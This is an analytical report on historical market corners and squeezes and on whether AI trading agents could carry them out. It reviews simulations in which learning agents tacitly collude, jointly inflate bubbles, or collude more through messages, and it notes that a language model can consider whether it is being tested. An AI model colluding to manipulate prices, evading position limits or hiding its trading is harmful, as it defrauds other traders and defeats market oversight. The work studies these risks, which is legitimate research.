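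BP still lost money. A vice president, James Summers, told his boss in an email that the traders had expected to sell 2 million barrels to the shorts at a gain of 25 cents a gallon and carry the other 3 million into March at a loss of 6 cents. He put the expected profit at about $20 million, but his per-gallon figures work out to a gain of $21 million on the sales and a loss of about $7.6 million on the rest, for a profit of a little over $13 million. By his account, they sold only about 700,000 barrels and carried 4.6 million into March. On 1 March, the next trading day after the squeeze peaked, the price averaged under 62 cents.

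Managers at BP reviewed the trade in a set of slides, *NGL Feb Value Trade Lessons Learned*. Before buying, the traders had forecast anything from a $5 million loss to a $15 million profit, with a 20% chance of losing money. They lost $10 million. Their worst mistake was overestimating how much propane had to stay in storage for the network to operate, and so could not be used for delivery. They assumed 1.6 to 2 million barrels, but the true figure was 0.7 million. A pipeline break on 15 February also kept propane in the caverns, and warm weather cut demand. The traders had to buy much of the extra supply themselves, because otherwise the shorts would have bought it to meet their delivery obligations.

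BP also could not sell the shorts as much propane as it wanted, because many of them reached their credit limits as the price rose. BP later agreed to pay about $303 million in penalties and compensation, according to the CFTC's *BP Agrees to Pay a Total of $303 Million in Sanctions* (2007). That was 30 times its loss on the trade.

### Two crypto tokens

In 2025, traders squeezed two markets on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that runs on its own blockchain. It specializes in perpetual futures, which never expire and pay out in cash. When a trader's margin runs out, the exchange closes the position. If there are too few willing buyers or sellers, a vault of customers' pooled money takes over the position.

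On 26 March, someone used three accounts holding about $7 million in total to bet both for and against JELLY, a little-known token. Arkham (2025), a company that traces blockchain transactions, called it market manipulation. According to CoinDesk (2025), the trader also bought the token itself, which pushed up its price and used up the margin behind the short position. The vault took over a short of 392 million tokens, about two-fifths of all JELLY. The position was worth only $3.7 million at the price where the trader had opened it, but at the worst point the vault was down $13.5 million.

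This was a squeeze and not a corner, because nobody owed anybody a token. It worked like the cash-settled example in the previous section, but the trader never collected the full gain. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) put the paper profit at $8.2 million before the exchange's validators, the operators who run its blockchain, voted to remove the contract. They did so within a day, whereas Comex had taken weeks to tighten its rules against the Hunts. The validators settled every position at $0.0095, the price at which the short had opened, and the vault finished with a profit of $703,000. Hyperliquid later promised to compensate other traders who had lost money (Lim, *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*).

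In August the squeezers kept their profits. Hyperliquid had listed a contract on XPL, the token of a new blockchain called Plasma, before the token existed, so the contract's price depended mostly on trading in the contract itself. A few large accounts bought everything on offer, and the price roughly tripled in minutes, to about $1.80. The exchange automatically closed the shorts' positions by buying at those prices. Blockchain analysts estimated that four accounts made about $47 million between them, and that one of the four had brought in about $16 million to trade with. Some of the losers expected to receive XPL when it was issued and had sold the contract to lock in a price. Like Phibro in 1980, they owed cash on their hedge immediately but couldn't yet raise any from the asset they were hedging.

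There is no public evidence that an AI agent took part in either squeeze, but nobody can rule it out, because a blockchain address doesn't show whether a person or a program is sending the orders. Both squeezes depended on a good understanding of the exchange's rules, which people evidently had.

Event contracts are often thinly traded too, but they are much harder to squeeze. On the main prediction markets, two traders who disagree can create a new pair of "yes" and "no" contracts by putting up a dollar between them, so nobody can buy up the whole supply. Each side also pays its largest possible loss in advance, so a rising price can't force anyone to buy. A trader can still move the price or try to influence the event, but neither is a corner.

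### What an AI agent would change

An AI agent might buy more skillfully than a human trader, so that its orders push the price up less. In the worked example, the cornerer makes nothing if her buying raises her average price to $11.34, but she would make about $20 million if better execution halved that increase. She would still need $195 million for the deliveries. At BP, the traders would have had to buy all 5.1 million barrels almost 5 cents a gallon more cheaply to avoid their $10 million loss. That is possible, since the price rose by more than 20 cents while they were buying. But they were already buying carefully. On 9 February they bought at least 300,000 barrels on the open market, mostly in small orders, and one of them was surprised by how little the price moved. Knowing that the network could run on 0.7 million barrels would have helped them more.

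Skill does not lower margin requirements. The exchange decides how much collateral each contract needs, and it can double the amount overnight, as Comex did for the Hunts. A better planner might have kept more of the $1.4 billion that the Hunts withdrew and met margin calls for longer, but would still have taken the loss on 195 million ounces of silver when the price fell by almost 80%. An agent also has only the money that its owner or a lender provides. The Hunts could offer an oil company as security and still had trouble borrowing. Retail brokers are stricter, and several that now allow agents cap the size of each order or rule out borrowing.

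The resale loss depends more on skill. Ryan was stuck with his shares, but Kosuga and Siegel profited as the price fell because they had found buyers in advance and sold short. A capable agent might come up with a similar plan, so it would be wrong to treat the resale loss as fixed. But the plan worked because the growers believed the pair's promises and somebody was willing to buy futures from them. An agent would need both, along with enough money to buy the onions first.

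AI probably helps most with finding thin markets. A simple program can already compare the number of open contracts with the amount of a token that is available to buy. A language model could also read each exchange's rulebook and work out how it sets prices and who takes over a failed position, which is what the JELLY squeeze depended on. A team of people might not bother with a market where they could make only $200,000, but an agent that costs a few dollars to run could check thousands of them. No one has documented this yet. The shorts in a small market also have little money to lose, so cheap searching could lead to many more small squeezes without making it any cheaper to corner silver or wheat.

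Customers could reach larger markets by pooling their money. If each of the 150,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts put in $1,000, they would have $150 million, about as much as BP's propane position was worth. Allen and colleagues mention a similar case without AI, from China in 2002, in which prosecutors accused seven people of using $700 million and 1,500 brokerage accounts to manipulate one company's shares. Pooling doesn't reduce the total cost, and customers can withdraw their money at any time, including during a margin call. But no customer has to be rich, and each account can stay under a position limit unless the exchange counts them together. Comex did so on 23 January 1980, when it told brokers to treat the accounts of the three Hunt brothers, Herbert's son Douglas and the Bermuda company as one.

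## Information: knowing who is short, and staying hidden

BP's traders could afford the propane, but they misjudged how much of it the shorts could find. A cornerer has to know how much can be delivered and how much the shorts still owe. She also has to hide the size of her position until the shorts can no longer get out cheaply, because anyone who sees a squeeze coming will charge her higher prices before it happens. Three cases from the 1990s left unusually good records of who knew what, and when.

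### Salomon Brothers and the two-year note

The US Treasury sells its notes at auction, and dealers start trading each issue several days earlier. A dealer who sells notes in this early market is short until settlement day, when he must deliver that exact issue. He can buy the notes at the auction, buy them from another holder or borrow them. A firm that wins most of an auction therefore knows, without seeing other dealers' positions, that those who sold early and won too little will have to buy or borrow the notes from the few holders.

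The Treasury let no bidder take more than 35% of an issue. Paul Mozer, who ran the government bond desk at the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers, got around the limit by bidding in customers' names without their knowledge. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) describes an auction of $9 billion of five-year notes in February 1991. Mozer bid for 35% of the issue three times, once for Salomon and once in the name of each of two customers, and Salomon ended up with 57%. He had a clerk record sham sales from the customers to Salomon and hold back the confirmations that would have alerted them.

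Mozer was almost caught because one of the two customers, Mercury Asset Management, happened to have the same parent company as the dealer S.G. Warburg, which bid $100 million of its own at the same yield. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed that the two bids together exceeded the 35% limit, and in April the Treasury wrote to Mercury, with a copy to Mozer. Mozer told Mercury that a clerk had made a mistake and asked it to keep the matter quiet. He then confessed to his boss, John Meriwether, and the next day submitted another false bid. Salomon's top executives agreed that somebody should tell the government, but nobody did for more than three months.

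On 22 May the Treasury auctioned $12.3 billion of two-year notes. Salomon bid $4.2 billion for itself, added $500 million to a customer's order without permission and failed to report $485 million that it had already bought in the early market. Together these gave it 42% of the issue. Its customers' genuine bids won most of the rest, bringing their combined share to 94%, according to the U.S. Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992). They won the notes by accepting a yield of 6.81% when the market expected about 6.83%, a difference worth less than $400 on $1 million of notes.

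The shorts now had to buy the notes or borrow them. Dealers borrow notes through repos, in which the holder lends a note in exchange for cash and pays interest on the cash until the note is returned. When many shorts need the same note, its holder pays a lower interest rate. Salomon paid one to two percentage points below the normal rate, which on $5 billion would save $4 million to $8 million a month. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Salomon and other holders agreed in June to limit how many notes they would lend, and that they controlled practically all the notes available for lending. Salomon paid $290 million to settle this and other charges, without admitting the conspiracy.

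Salomon could not hide the squeeze itself. Rumors began before the notes changed hands, and a week after the auction, Treasury staff called the SEC about strange prices and complaints from traders. The false bids stayed secret until 9 August, when Salomon disclosed them after investigators asked for documents. But Mozer needed secrecy only until the auction closed, because by then the shorts had missed their chance to bid higher.

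### Sumitomo's copper

Yasuo Hamanaka ran the copper business of the Japanese trading company Sumitomo from 1987 until May 1996. His team lost money early on and speculated in futures to win it back. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation* (1998) finds that he recorded the unauthorized trades in personal notebooks instead of the company's books. Sumitomo settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

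From late 1993 Hamanaka worked with a New York merchant, Global Minerals & Metals. Global signed contracts to sell Sumitomo almost 1.2 million tonnes of copper over four years, which gave both firms a commercial excuse for enormous positions. Half of the copper due in 1995 and 1996 went straight back to Global's supplier instead of to Sumitomo. Hamanaka also forged his superiors' signatures so that Global could trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit.

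By the end of September 1995, Hamanaka and Global held contracts, spread over several brokers, to receive nearly 2 million tonnes of copper on the London Metal Exchange (LME). The exchange's warehouses held only about 217,000 tonnes in late November. The contracts could run as far as 27 months ahead, so they would never all have fallen due together, but the two needed only a fraction of them. That autumn they took delivery and kept the copper off the market, telling brokers that they were looking for high-grade metal for customers. By 24 November they owned 93% of the warehouse stock through one broker alone, and at times they controlled all of it. The price of copper for immediate delivery rose to over $300 a tonne above the price for later delivery.

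That broker was Merrill Lynch, and some of its staff saw through the story. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Global Minerals & Metals Corp* (1999), they knew that by 6 November the pair owned more than 70% of the stock, that little of it seemed to be going to customers, and that the pair had not used a $100 million credit line set up for the supposed shipments. Merrill kept financing them, with over half a billion dollars, and made money by lending out some of the copper while it was scarce. It later paid a $15 million penalty without admitting the findings.

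Hamanaka had hidden his notebooks and losses for years, but his hold on the copper market attracted attention almost at once. On 14 June 1996 the CFTC (1996) announced that it had been investigating the copper market and Sumitomo's trading for more than seven months, so the investigation began around the time the warehouses were changing hands. Sumitomo had told the CFTC about the hidden losses only the day before the announcement. Copper fell from about $2,800 a tonne to below $2,000 after Sumitomo announced Hamanaka's dismissal, and the company reported losses of $2.6 billion. It paid the CFTC $150 million, and a Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sumitomo to Settle 6 Copper Suits for $99 Million*.

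Sumitomo said that his superiors knew nothing. The CFTC made no finding on that, but it agreed with the Japanese court that the company had looked at the profits he reported, trusted him too much and ignored warnings.

### A squeeze in British government bonds

The third case is an attempted squeeze in the March 1998 futures contract on UK government bonds, known as gilts, at the London futures exchange LIFFE. Merrick, Naik and Yadav (2005), in *Strategic Trading Behavior and Price Distortion in a Manipulated Market*, obtained regulatory records of the trades of 17 dealers, including the identities of buyers and sellers.

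Shorts could deliver any of five bonds, and the exchange adjusted the price for each using a formula that assumed bonds yielded 9%. Yields had fallen to about 6% by early 1998, which made one bond, the 9% Treasury 2008, by far the cheapest to deliver. A short who couldn't get it would have to deliver the next cheapest and lose about 2% of face value. Traders could work this out from public prices, and could also see that such contracts typically called for one and a half to two times as much of the cheapest bond as existed.

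In early September 1997 two customers bought £1.5 billion of the bond, 27% of the issue. They traded through several dealers, and the price didn't move. One of those dealers seems to have understood what they were doing, and began buying for itself later that month.

A different kind of trade alerted the market as a whole. In early October two more customers arranged to borrow the bond from 20 February to 20 March, a period that included 9 March, the last day for delivering it. Such loans carry almost no interest-rate risk, but they give the borrower control of the bond when the shorts need it. Another dealer handled some of these loans, recognized their purpose and took on up to £2 billion of them itself.

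| Period | How far the bond was overpriced (% of face value) | What traders were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept–15 Oct | 0.08 on average | Two customers buy 27% of the issue; one dealer follows; the unusual loans begin |
| 16 Oct–4 Nov | Rises to 0.77 | Another dealer builds up the loans; the rest of the market notices |
| 5 Nov–9 Jan | About 0.67 | More customers join the squeeze; others bet against it |
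| 12–27 Jan | Rises to 1.00 | Both sides trade heavily |
| 28 Jan–13 Feb | Falls to 0.67 | Traders apparently start to expect the Bank of England to act |
| 16 Feb–4 March | Falls to 0.24 | The Bank offers to lend the bond |

By December each side had about £5 billion at stake. A dealer who delivers late in the bond market loses only some interest, but a futures short who delivers late faces ruinous fines. The squeezers could therefore threaten to return borrowed bonds late and leave a short unable to deliver. On 16 February the Bank of England offered to lend the bond overnight, at zero interest, to dealers hit by such late returns. The chance of a successful squeeze implied by the futures price fell from 27% to 14% that day, and no dealer ever had to use the offer.

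Merrick and colleagues separated the profits due to the squeeze from those due to the general fall in interest rates. The squeezers had a paper profit of £28 million in late January but finished with a loss of about £1 million. The ten dealers and customers who had bet against them made £13 million. Other customers, who had mostly sold the bond early and bought it back when it was most overpriced, lost almost £12 million.

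### Better information for both sides

The cornerers in these cases mostly used information that was easy to get. Mozer saw his customers' bids, Hamanaka could look up the LME's stocks, and the gilt traders needed little more than a table of bond prices. An AI agent could do the same calculations for far more markets. For goods that travel by sea, it could also combine ship-tracking data with satellite pictures of ports and storage tanks to estimate how much will arrive before delivery. That might help a cornerer avoid Leiter's mistake of misjudging supply, though this data would not have shown BP how much propane had to stay underground. The shorts can buy the same pictures and use them to find supplies or notice hoarding. These claims about what models could do still need testing.

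Inferring who is short is harder. Futures exchanges publish the open interest but not the names of the holders. On Hyperliquid, however, a program can read the positions of individual accounts on the blockchain. That helps an agent looking for shorts to squeeze, but it also lets the shorts see the agent's positions. In other markets, order flow gives the best clues, and brokers and dealers see much more of it than outsiders do. If the dealers who handled the first gilt purchases had used a model to search their own records, more of them might have understood the purchases.

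A cornerer's agent could also try to disguise its buying by splitting a large purchase into many small orders, and an agent that learned when to trade might do this better than existing programs. But there was already little room for improvement in 1997, when two customers bought more than a quarter of a gilt issue without moving the price. The borrowing over the delivery date exposed their squeeze. Every cornerer has to keep the goods from the shorts when delivery is due, and splitting orders doesn't hide that.

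Software might make it harder to hide trades from an employer. A broker logs every order an agent places, so a secret record like Hamanaka's notebooks would exist only if somebody deliberately created one. But an owner who looked only at the profits would still learn as little about the trades as Sumitomo did.

### Rivals who can see the order

Other traders might use models to detect the buying early and trade against it. Cartea, Chang and Graumans (2025) reported that fast traders in real markets profit at the expense of slower ones. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, tried to reproduce this in a simulated market. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to act as market maker, while another program executed a large order in equal slices, at a little under 5% of the market's normal trading volume.

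The researchers told the market maker whether the large trader was present and whether he was buying or selling, so it did not have to detect the order itself. When he was buying, the market maker's Sharpe ratio, a measure of profit relative to its ups and downs, rose from about 40 to 150. When he was selling, it fell from 38 to −5. Even with this information, the market maker learned to profit only from buy orders. The researchers also trained it for longer, but its holdings became much the same whether the large trader was buying or selling, so they tested the earlier version.

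The large trader didn't suffer either. His cost from moving the price was almost nothing on purchases and 0.02% on sales, compared with 0.07% and 0.10% in a test without the market maker. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the program may have made its money by steadying prices and managing its holdings well rather than by buying ahead of him. They left detecting large orders to future research. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a real cornerer, who would trade less predictably and whom rivals would first have to detect.

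The less she has bought when rivals notice her, the more it would hurt her. In the worked example, she made $40 million on 30 million contracts bought at $10 each. If rivals noticed her after 10 million contracts, she could pay an average of up to $12 for the rest without losing money. If they noticed after 2 million, she could pay an average of only $11.43.

Rivals who spot a corner may prefer to join it. The first two dealers to understand the gilt squeeze both joined it, and Merrill Lynch financed Hamanaka's corner. A model that learns only from its profits could learn to do the same. Its buying would raise the price the cornerer has to pay, but it would also hold more of the supply that the shorts need. Traders who bet against a squeeze may have to bear losses first. In late January 1998 those who had bet against the gilt squeeze were £18 million down, and they recovered only as the Bank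 of England's intervention approached.

Better models will probably make it harder to corner large, busy markets quietly, because many well-equipped firms will be watching, and any one of them can move the price against the manipulator. In thin markets that few firms watch, the advantage may go to whichever agent first works out the supply and identifies who is short. Confidence in both judgments should be low, because the evidence comes from three squeezes that somebody noticed, and a corner that nobody noticed would have left no such record.

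## Coordination: whether separate agents could act as one

Most of the corners described so far involved partners. The Hunts had two Saudi investors, Kosuga had Siegel, and Hamanaka had a New York merchant. Partners bring money, and their separate accounts help when an exchange limits how much any one trader may hold. But a partner can usually do better by selling before the others. In the gold corner of 1869, Jay Gould sold heavily while his partner James Fisk was still bidding up the price.

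### Why partners defect

Suppose the exchange in the worked example limits each trader to 2.5 million contracts in the delivery month. A squeeze is then profitable only if the longs together hold more than about 17.3 million contracts, so it takes seven traders at the limit, who would hold 17.5 million. Their most profitable choice is to take delivery of 13.25 million units, which raises the price to $11.63. Each trader takes about 1.9 million units and sells the other 0.6 million contracts to the shorts. Each needs $19 million in cash and earns $40,000. That profit is only 1.6 cents a contract, so it disappears if the traders' own buying raises the price they pay by two cents.

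Suppose one of the seven takes no deliveries and sells all his contracts. The shorts need to find fewer units, so the price reaches only $10.68. But he sells four times as many contracts as planned and has no goods to resell, so he makes $1.7 million. The other six lose more than $500,000 each.

| Traders at the limit | Profit each if all keep to the plan | Profit of one who takes no deliveries | Profit of each of the others |
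|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $0.04m | $1.70m | −$0.53m |
| 8 | $0.64m | $3.36m | $0.02m |
| 12 | $3.34m | $9.84m | $2.63m |
| 16 | $6.26m | $16.21m | $5.52m |

A bigger group can survive one defector because the others still make money, but each member earns far more by defecting than by keeping to the plan. If every trader considers only his own profit that month, a group of eleven or fewer won't squeeze the shorts. A group of twelve might, but each member would take so few deliveries that the price would rise by only 31 cents, and each would earn about $55,000 instead of $3.3 million.

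Traders who expect to work together again have a reason to keep their word. If one defection ends the partnership, a trader in the group of twelve should keep to the plan only if he thinks the same squeeze has at least a two-thirds chance of working again each month. In the group of seven, he would need to be about 98% sure. Both thresholds are high for a corner, because shorts who lost money in March will ask for a higher price in April, and the exchange will be watching.

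If one person owned all seven accounts, nobody would be tempted to defect, but the exchange could count them as one, as Comex did with the Hunts' accounts. A group that wants to get around the limit needs really separate owners, who can betray each other. Human partners usually deal with this risk by talking, which leaves evidence. AI agents might be able to cooperate without talking.

### Two programs that learned to hold back

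The main evidence comes from simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In each round of their market, traders buy and sell a contract that expires when the round ends. Two speculators know exactly what it will be worth. Some traders buy and sell at random, and a group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and random traders' orders, but not who placed them.

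When the contract is worth more than average, both speculators want to buy, and each one's buying raises the price for the other. If they acted as a cartel, each would trade three-quarters as much as if they competed and, according to the model's formulas, earn about one-eighth more.

Dou and colleagues handed the speculators' decisions to two programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores. There is a row for each combination of the last price, the last value and the current value, and a column for each of 15 order sizes, which makes 46,500 scores in all. After each round, the program updates the score for the order it has just placed:

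new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit in this round + 0.95 × best score in the row for the next round)

The 0.01 is the forgetting rate, which sets how fast new results replace old ones. The 0.95 means future profits count almost as much as present ones. The program often picks order sizes at random at first, but gradually does so less, until it almost always places the order with the highest score. It has no description of the market and can't see the other program's orders or send it messages. The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

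When there was little random trading, the programs averaged about 0.75 on a collusion scale where 0 is the profit of competing traders and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. They captured most of the extra profit available from collusion, but their profits were still only about 10% higher than competitors would have earned. They made this extra money almost entirely from the investors who ignored news.

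The programs reached this outcome through what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the last price looked normal for the contract's value, and aggressively after it had moved too far. To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order from the random traders. A tiny order had no effect on what the programs did next, but orders equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a speculator's usual trade set off nearly identical bursts of aggressive trading, as one would expect if the programs respond to a threshold. The researchers also forced one program to trade more than it had learned to. It gained in that round at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the tables, so that the programs had nothing to react to, the measure of collusion fell to zero.

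Neither program had to understand that it was punishing anyone. While both were mostly trading at random, large orders did better on average than small ones, so the programs began by trading aggressively. This pushed prices far from normal and kept profits low, which gave the table rows for such prices low scores. An aggressive order placed after a normal price led to those prices, so its score slowly fell too, eventually below that of a cautious order. Once both programs switched to cautious orders, their profits rose, which reinforced the switch.

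### Collusion by bad learning

When random trading was very heavy, the programs again earned well above the competitive level, this time because of a bias in how they learned. With so much noise, a large order could lose badly through bad luck. The program then gave that order a low score and stopped placing it, so the score was rarely corrected. After a lucky result, the program kept placing the order, and further results brought the score back to its true level. Both programs therefore ended up trading cautiously. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more, the other did not react.

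Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". The distinction matters for predicting what better agents will do. With a forgetting rate of 0.001, which makes learning slower but more accurate, the measure of collusion in the noisy market was only about 0.1. But the researchers argue that traders may not want better learners, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. In one experiment, programs that could choose their own forgetting rates jointly settled on crude learning.

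This reply is hard to accept for competing firms. Dou and colleagues also find that in the noisy market, a speculator has a strong incentive to use a better learning algorithm when its rival uses a poor one. Trading firms spend heavily on this kind of advantage, and a firm that found its program traded too cautiously would probably replace it. Collusion through bad learning could still occur, but it seems unlikely to last among well-funded rivals.

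The price-trigger route works only if the price shows each trader roughly what the others did. The researchers prove that such coordination can't last among fully rational traders when random trading is heavy. It also fails when the market maker cares mostly about setting an accurate price, because the speculators must then trade so cautiously to protect their information that their orders barely show in the price.

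Partners in a corner face a similar conflict, because the better they hide their buying from the shorts, the less they can learn about each other from the price. Warehouse records might show that somebody has put delivered goods back on the market, but only afterward. On Hyperliquid, where positions are public, a group of agents could police itself, because the others would almost immediately see a member selling.

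### A bubble built together

Trading less is a mild kind of manipulation, if it is manipulation at all. A follow-up project, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), examines whether agents can coordinate on something more active. It describes a market with a few informed speculators, some investors who buy because the price has risen, and other traders who want to bet against mispricing but lack the means to correct it fully.

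In this market, the speculators can profit by buying together. Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from $10 to $11. If the speculators buy enough to push the price to $12, trend followers join in and might take it to $13. The speculators then sell to the trend followers, and the price falls back to $11. The same plan works in reverse, with the speculators selling to drive the price too low. These prices are invented, but *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations that follow the same sequence.

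Dou identifies two reasons why such plans tend to collapse. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others, even if all of them preferred the joint plan at the start. If no large bubble has formed, the group can do little to punish anyone who broke the plan. The seven traders in the worked example face both problems. Each is tempted to sell when the price is high, and if the squeeze never starts, there are no profits to withhold from whoever spoiled it.

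Even so, the simulated speculators learned to overcome both problems. They used reinforcement learning with an added planning module, which helps a program work out how its current orders will affect its later opportunities. Without communicating, they arrived at what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. When trend following was strong, they inflated prices together and then sold together. According to Goldstein, the simpler programs from the earlier study, which only react to past results, behaved differently. The planning agents' behavior is the most worrying result in the literature on coordination because they learned to build up positions and get out of them in step, as cornerers must.

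The planners' advantage depends heavily on who else is in the market. To profit from a bubble, they need trend followers to sell to, and those followers can lose only what they choose to invest. If most traders had learned to expect such a pattern, there would be fewer followers and a smaller bubble.

### What the simulations leave out

The programs in the first study look primitive beside current AI systems. Dou and colleagues chose them because anyone can inspect a table of scores and see why a program acts as it does. They also found that giving the programs more to remember, such as past orders or a longer price history, made price-trigger collusion stronger. This is a reasonable reply to the concern that the programs are too simple, but only for the price-trigger result, not for the result that depends on poor learning.

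Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round for every second that US stock markets are open, that would take between about 3 and 8,500 years. No firm would train an agent that way on live markets or need to, since the researchers' 400 processor cores could finish an experiment in six hours or less. The more serious difficulty is that the two programs trained together, so each learned to respond to the opponent it would go on trading with. Seven firms would normally train their agents separately, each in its own simulator, and their agents might react to different prices or not react to each other at all. The agents could adapt once they were trading, but with a monthly contract they would have only twelve chances a year to practice a corner.

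Collusion was still substantial when the two programs had different forgetting rates, although both used the same basic method. The number of traders mattered more. In the quiet market, collusion weakened steadily once there were four or more speculators, up to the study's maximum of nine. In the noisy market, it strengthened as the number grew, but because of the learning error that a better program would avoid. The smallest profitable squeeze in the worked example needs seven traders, which is in the range where price-trigger collusion had begun to weaken.

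Goldstein responds to the complaint that simulations may not carry over to real markets by arguing that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This is true of an agent that is only a table of scores, but it may not be true of a language model, which can consider whether it is in a test. In either case, the reply does not address the complaint, which is about whether the simulated market resembles a real one, with its changing rules, its many strategies and competitors who copy whatever makes money.

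Evidence from real financial markets is scarce, partly because outsiders don't know which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues mention that former SEC chairman Gary Gensler has described machines in high-frequency trading as already cooperating without human input, but this is an official's observation, not a measurement. They also cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices. But petrol stations post their prices publicly all day and can respond to rivals within hours, advantages that partners in a corner lack.

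Most importantly, these markets leave out the defining features of a corner. Nobody owes anyone a good, there is no deliverable supply to run out, and the programs have no position limits to get around. In the first study, a program colludes by trading less, which reduces both its own risk and its effect on the price. A cornerer's partner has to bear a cost for the group by buying goods that he will resell at a loss, and he gets nothing in return if too few of the others do the same.

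A learner like those in the noisy market would probably soon stop taking deliveries. In the worked example, each delivered unit loses 50 cents and raises the price only once the group has demanded more than 10 million units. Seven agents acting at random would mostly incur the loss without the gain. The learning error that made the programs collude in the first study would then keep them from carrying out a squeeze.

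### When success depends on numbers

Economists' models of speculative currency attacks resemble this problem more closely. Traders sell a currency that a central bank has promised to support. If enough of them sell, the bank gives up and the sellers profit, but a lone seller loses. Yang, of the Swiss Finance Institute, simulated such attacks with Q-learning traders and reported that these traders may coordinate on a crisis more effectively than humans, especially when the currency's true value is very uncertain. Giving the Q-learning traders more accurate private information made crises less likely.

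This suggests that learning agents can sometimes get past the threshold at which joint action becomes profitable. In a successful speculative attack, each speculator profits from his own sales, so he has no reason to hold back once he expects enough others to join. In a squeeze, however, the more delivery the others take, the more a trader gains by taking none.

The last stage of a corner looks more like a run on an investment fund, because the traders who leave early do best. The working paper *Ex Machina* tested AI investors in such a fund, where withdrawals by some made it costlier for the rest to stay. Q-learning investors acted together but withdrew early too often. In a Q&A about the study, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) said that "they often coordinate on the wrong thing". Language-model investors came closer to what economic theory recommends, but they held different beliefs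 about the situation, so they coordinated less well and their withdrawals were harder to predict.

Neither Q-learning agents nor language-model agents look like ideal partners in a corner. A group of Q-learning agents might all sell as soon as the price starts to rise, which would help the shorts. Language-model agents might be less prone to panic, but also less likely to agree on when to sell. A fund run is only an analogy, since its investors have no position to build and no supply to control, but it does test how agents behave at the moment when partnerships are most likely to break.

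### Agents that can talk

Language models, unlike Q-learning tables, can discuss a plan. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had language models act as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. How readily they colluded depended on the model, and pressure from authority figures and oversight also affected their behavior.

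Exchanging messages could solve some of the difficulties of the group of seven. The agents could divide the deliveries equally, settle on a price and agree when to sell, instead of discovering the plan through millions of rounds of trial and error. They could also explain the plan to new members. Roberts suggests that customers' agents might confer before moving into an asset, which would be much easier with messages than through tacit learning.

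Talk does not change the payoffs, however. After agreeing to take 1.9 million units each, every agent would still earn far more by taking none, and an agent working for a single customer would serve that customer best by breaking the agreement. To keep the agreement, the agents would need a way to penalize defectors or commit themselves in advance. On a blockchain, they could in principle lock up collateral in a program that pays it to the others if one of them sells early. No one has shown agents doing this for a corner, and a public contract would also reveal the squeeze to the people it was meant to trap. Messages between agents would also leave records, making an agreement easier to prove where the law requires one.

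### Many copies of one model

Agents might also act alike without communicating, because they run on the same model. If thousands of customers ask one model to find a good trade, many of them may get the same answer. Even if each agent is unlikely to join a squeeze, their combined effect on it can be large.

Suppose 20 separately owned agents watch the contract in the worked example, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of deciding to buy up to the limit of 2.5 million contracts. If they decide independently, the chance that at least seven buy is about 1 in 400. If they all run on one model and always reach the same decision, the chance is 1 in 10. Real agents would fall between these cases, because their owners give them different instructions and amounts of money, and the same model can answer the same question differently. But a limit on each account provides less protection as the agents' judgments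 overlap more.

Dou and colleagues compare shared models to a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which competing firms coordinate through a common supplier. Their programs all used the same algorithm, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, make a related argument with a theoretical model in which the risk to the whole financial system rises as more investors adopt AI with correlated signals. But correlated errors can cause a crash without enabling anyone to dictate a price.

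Shared models could also weaken the temptation to defect. If seven copies always did the same thing, none could sell while the others took delivery. They would all follow the plan and earn $40,000 each, or all sell at once and earn nothing. A copy that knew this would have a reason to keep to the plan even without a threat of punishment. This is only an argument, and it requires the copies to be nearly identical when they decide. If one customer tells her agent to take profits at 5% and another tells his to wait, the agents will act differently even if they run on the same model. *Ex Machina* shows how differing beliefs can weaken coordination among language models acting as investors.

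Copies of an agent would also push up the price for each other. Seven agents that spot the same opportunity will tend to buy at the same time, and a two-cent increase is enough to eliminate the group's profit. Twelve agents could pay up to $1.34 a contract more than the starting price and still break even, but only if all of them kept to the plan afterwards. A crowd of similar agents is therefore more likely to cause a brief, accidental price jump than a profitable squeeze, unless its members can also spread out their purchases and share the deliveries.

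### From a bubble to a corner

The joint bubble is the closest published experiments have come to a corner by separate agents. A corner should be easier than a bubble in one respect, because it relies on short sellers, who must buy to cover their positions, rather than on trend followers, who can stop buying.

In other respects, a corner is much harder to coordinate than a bubble. Every member of a bubble can make money the same way, by buying early and selling in time. In a corner, some members have to pay for the goods, keep them away from the shorts and accept the resale loss, while the rest can profit without contributing. The members also have to estimate the deliverable supply correctly, which BP's traders failed to do even though they worked for one company and could speak freely. Finally, a bubble can begin with whatever the speculators hold, but the squeeze in the worked example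 is worthless with fewer than seven traders.

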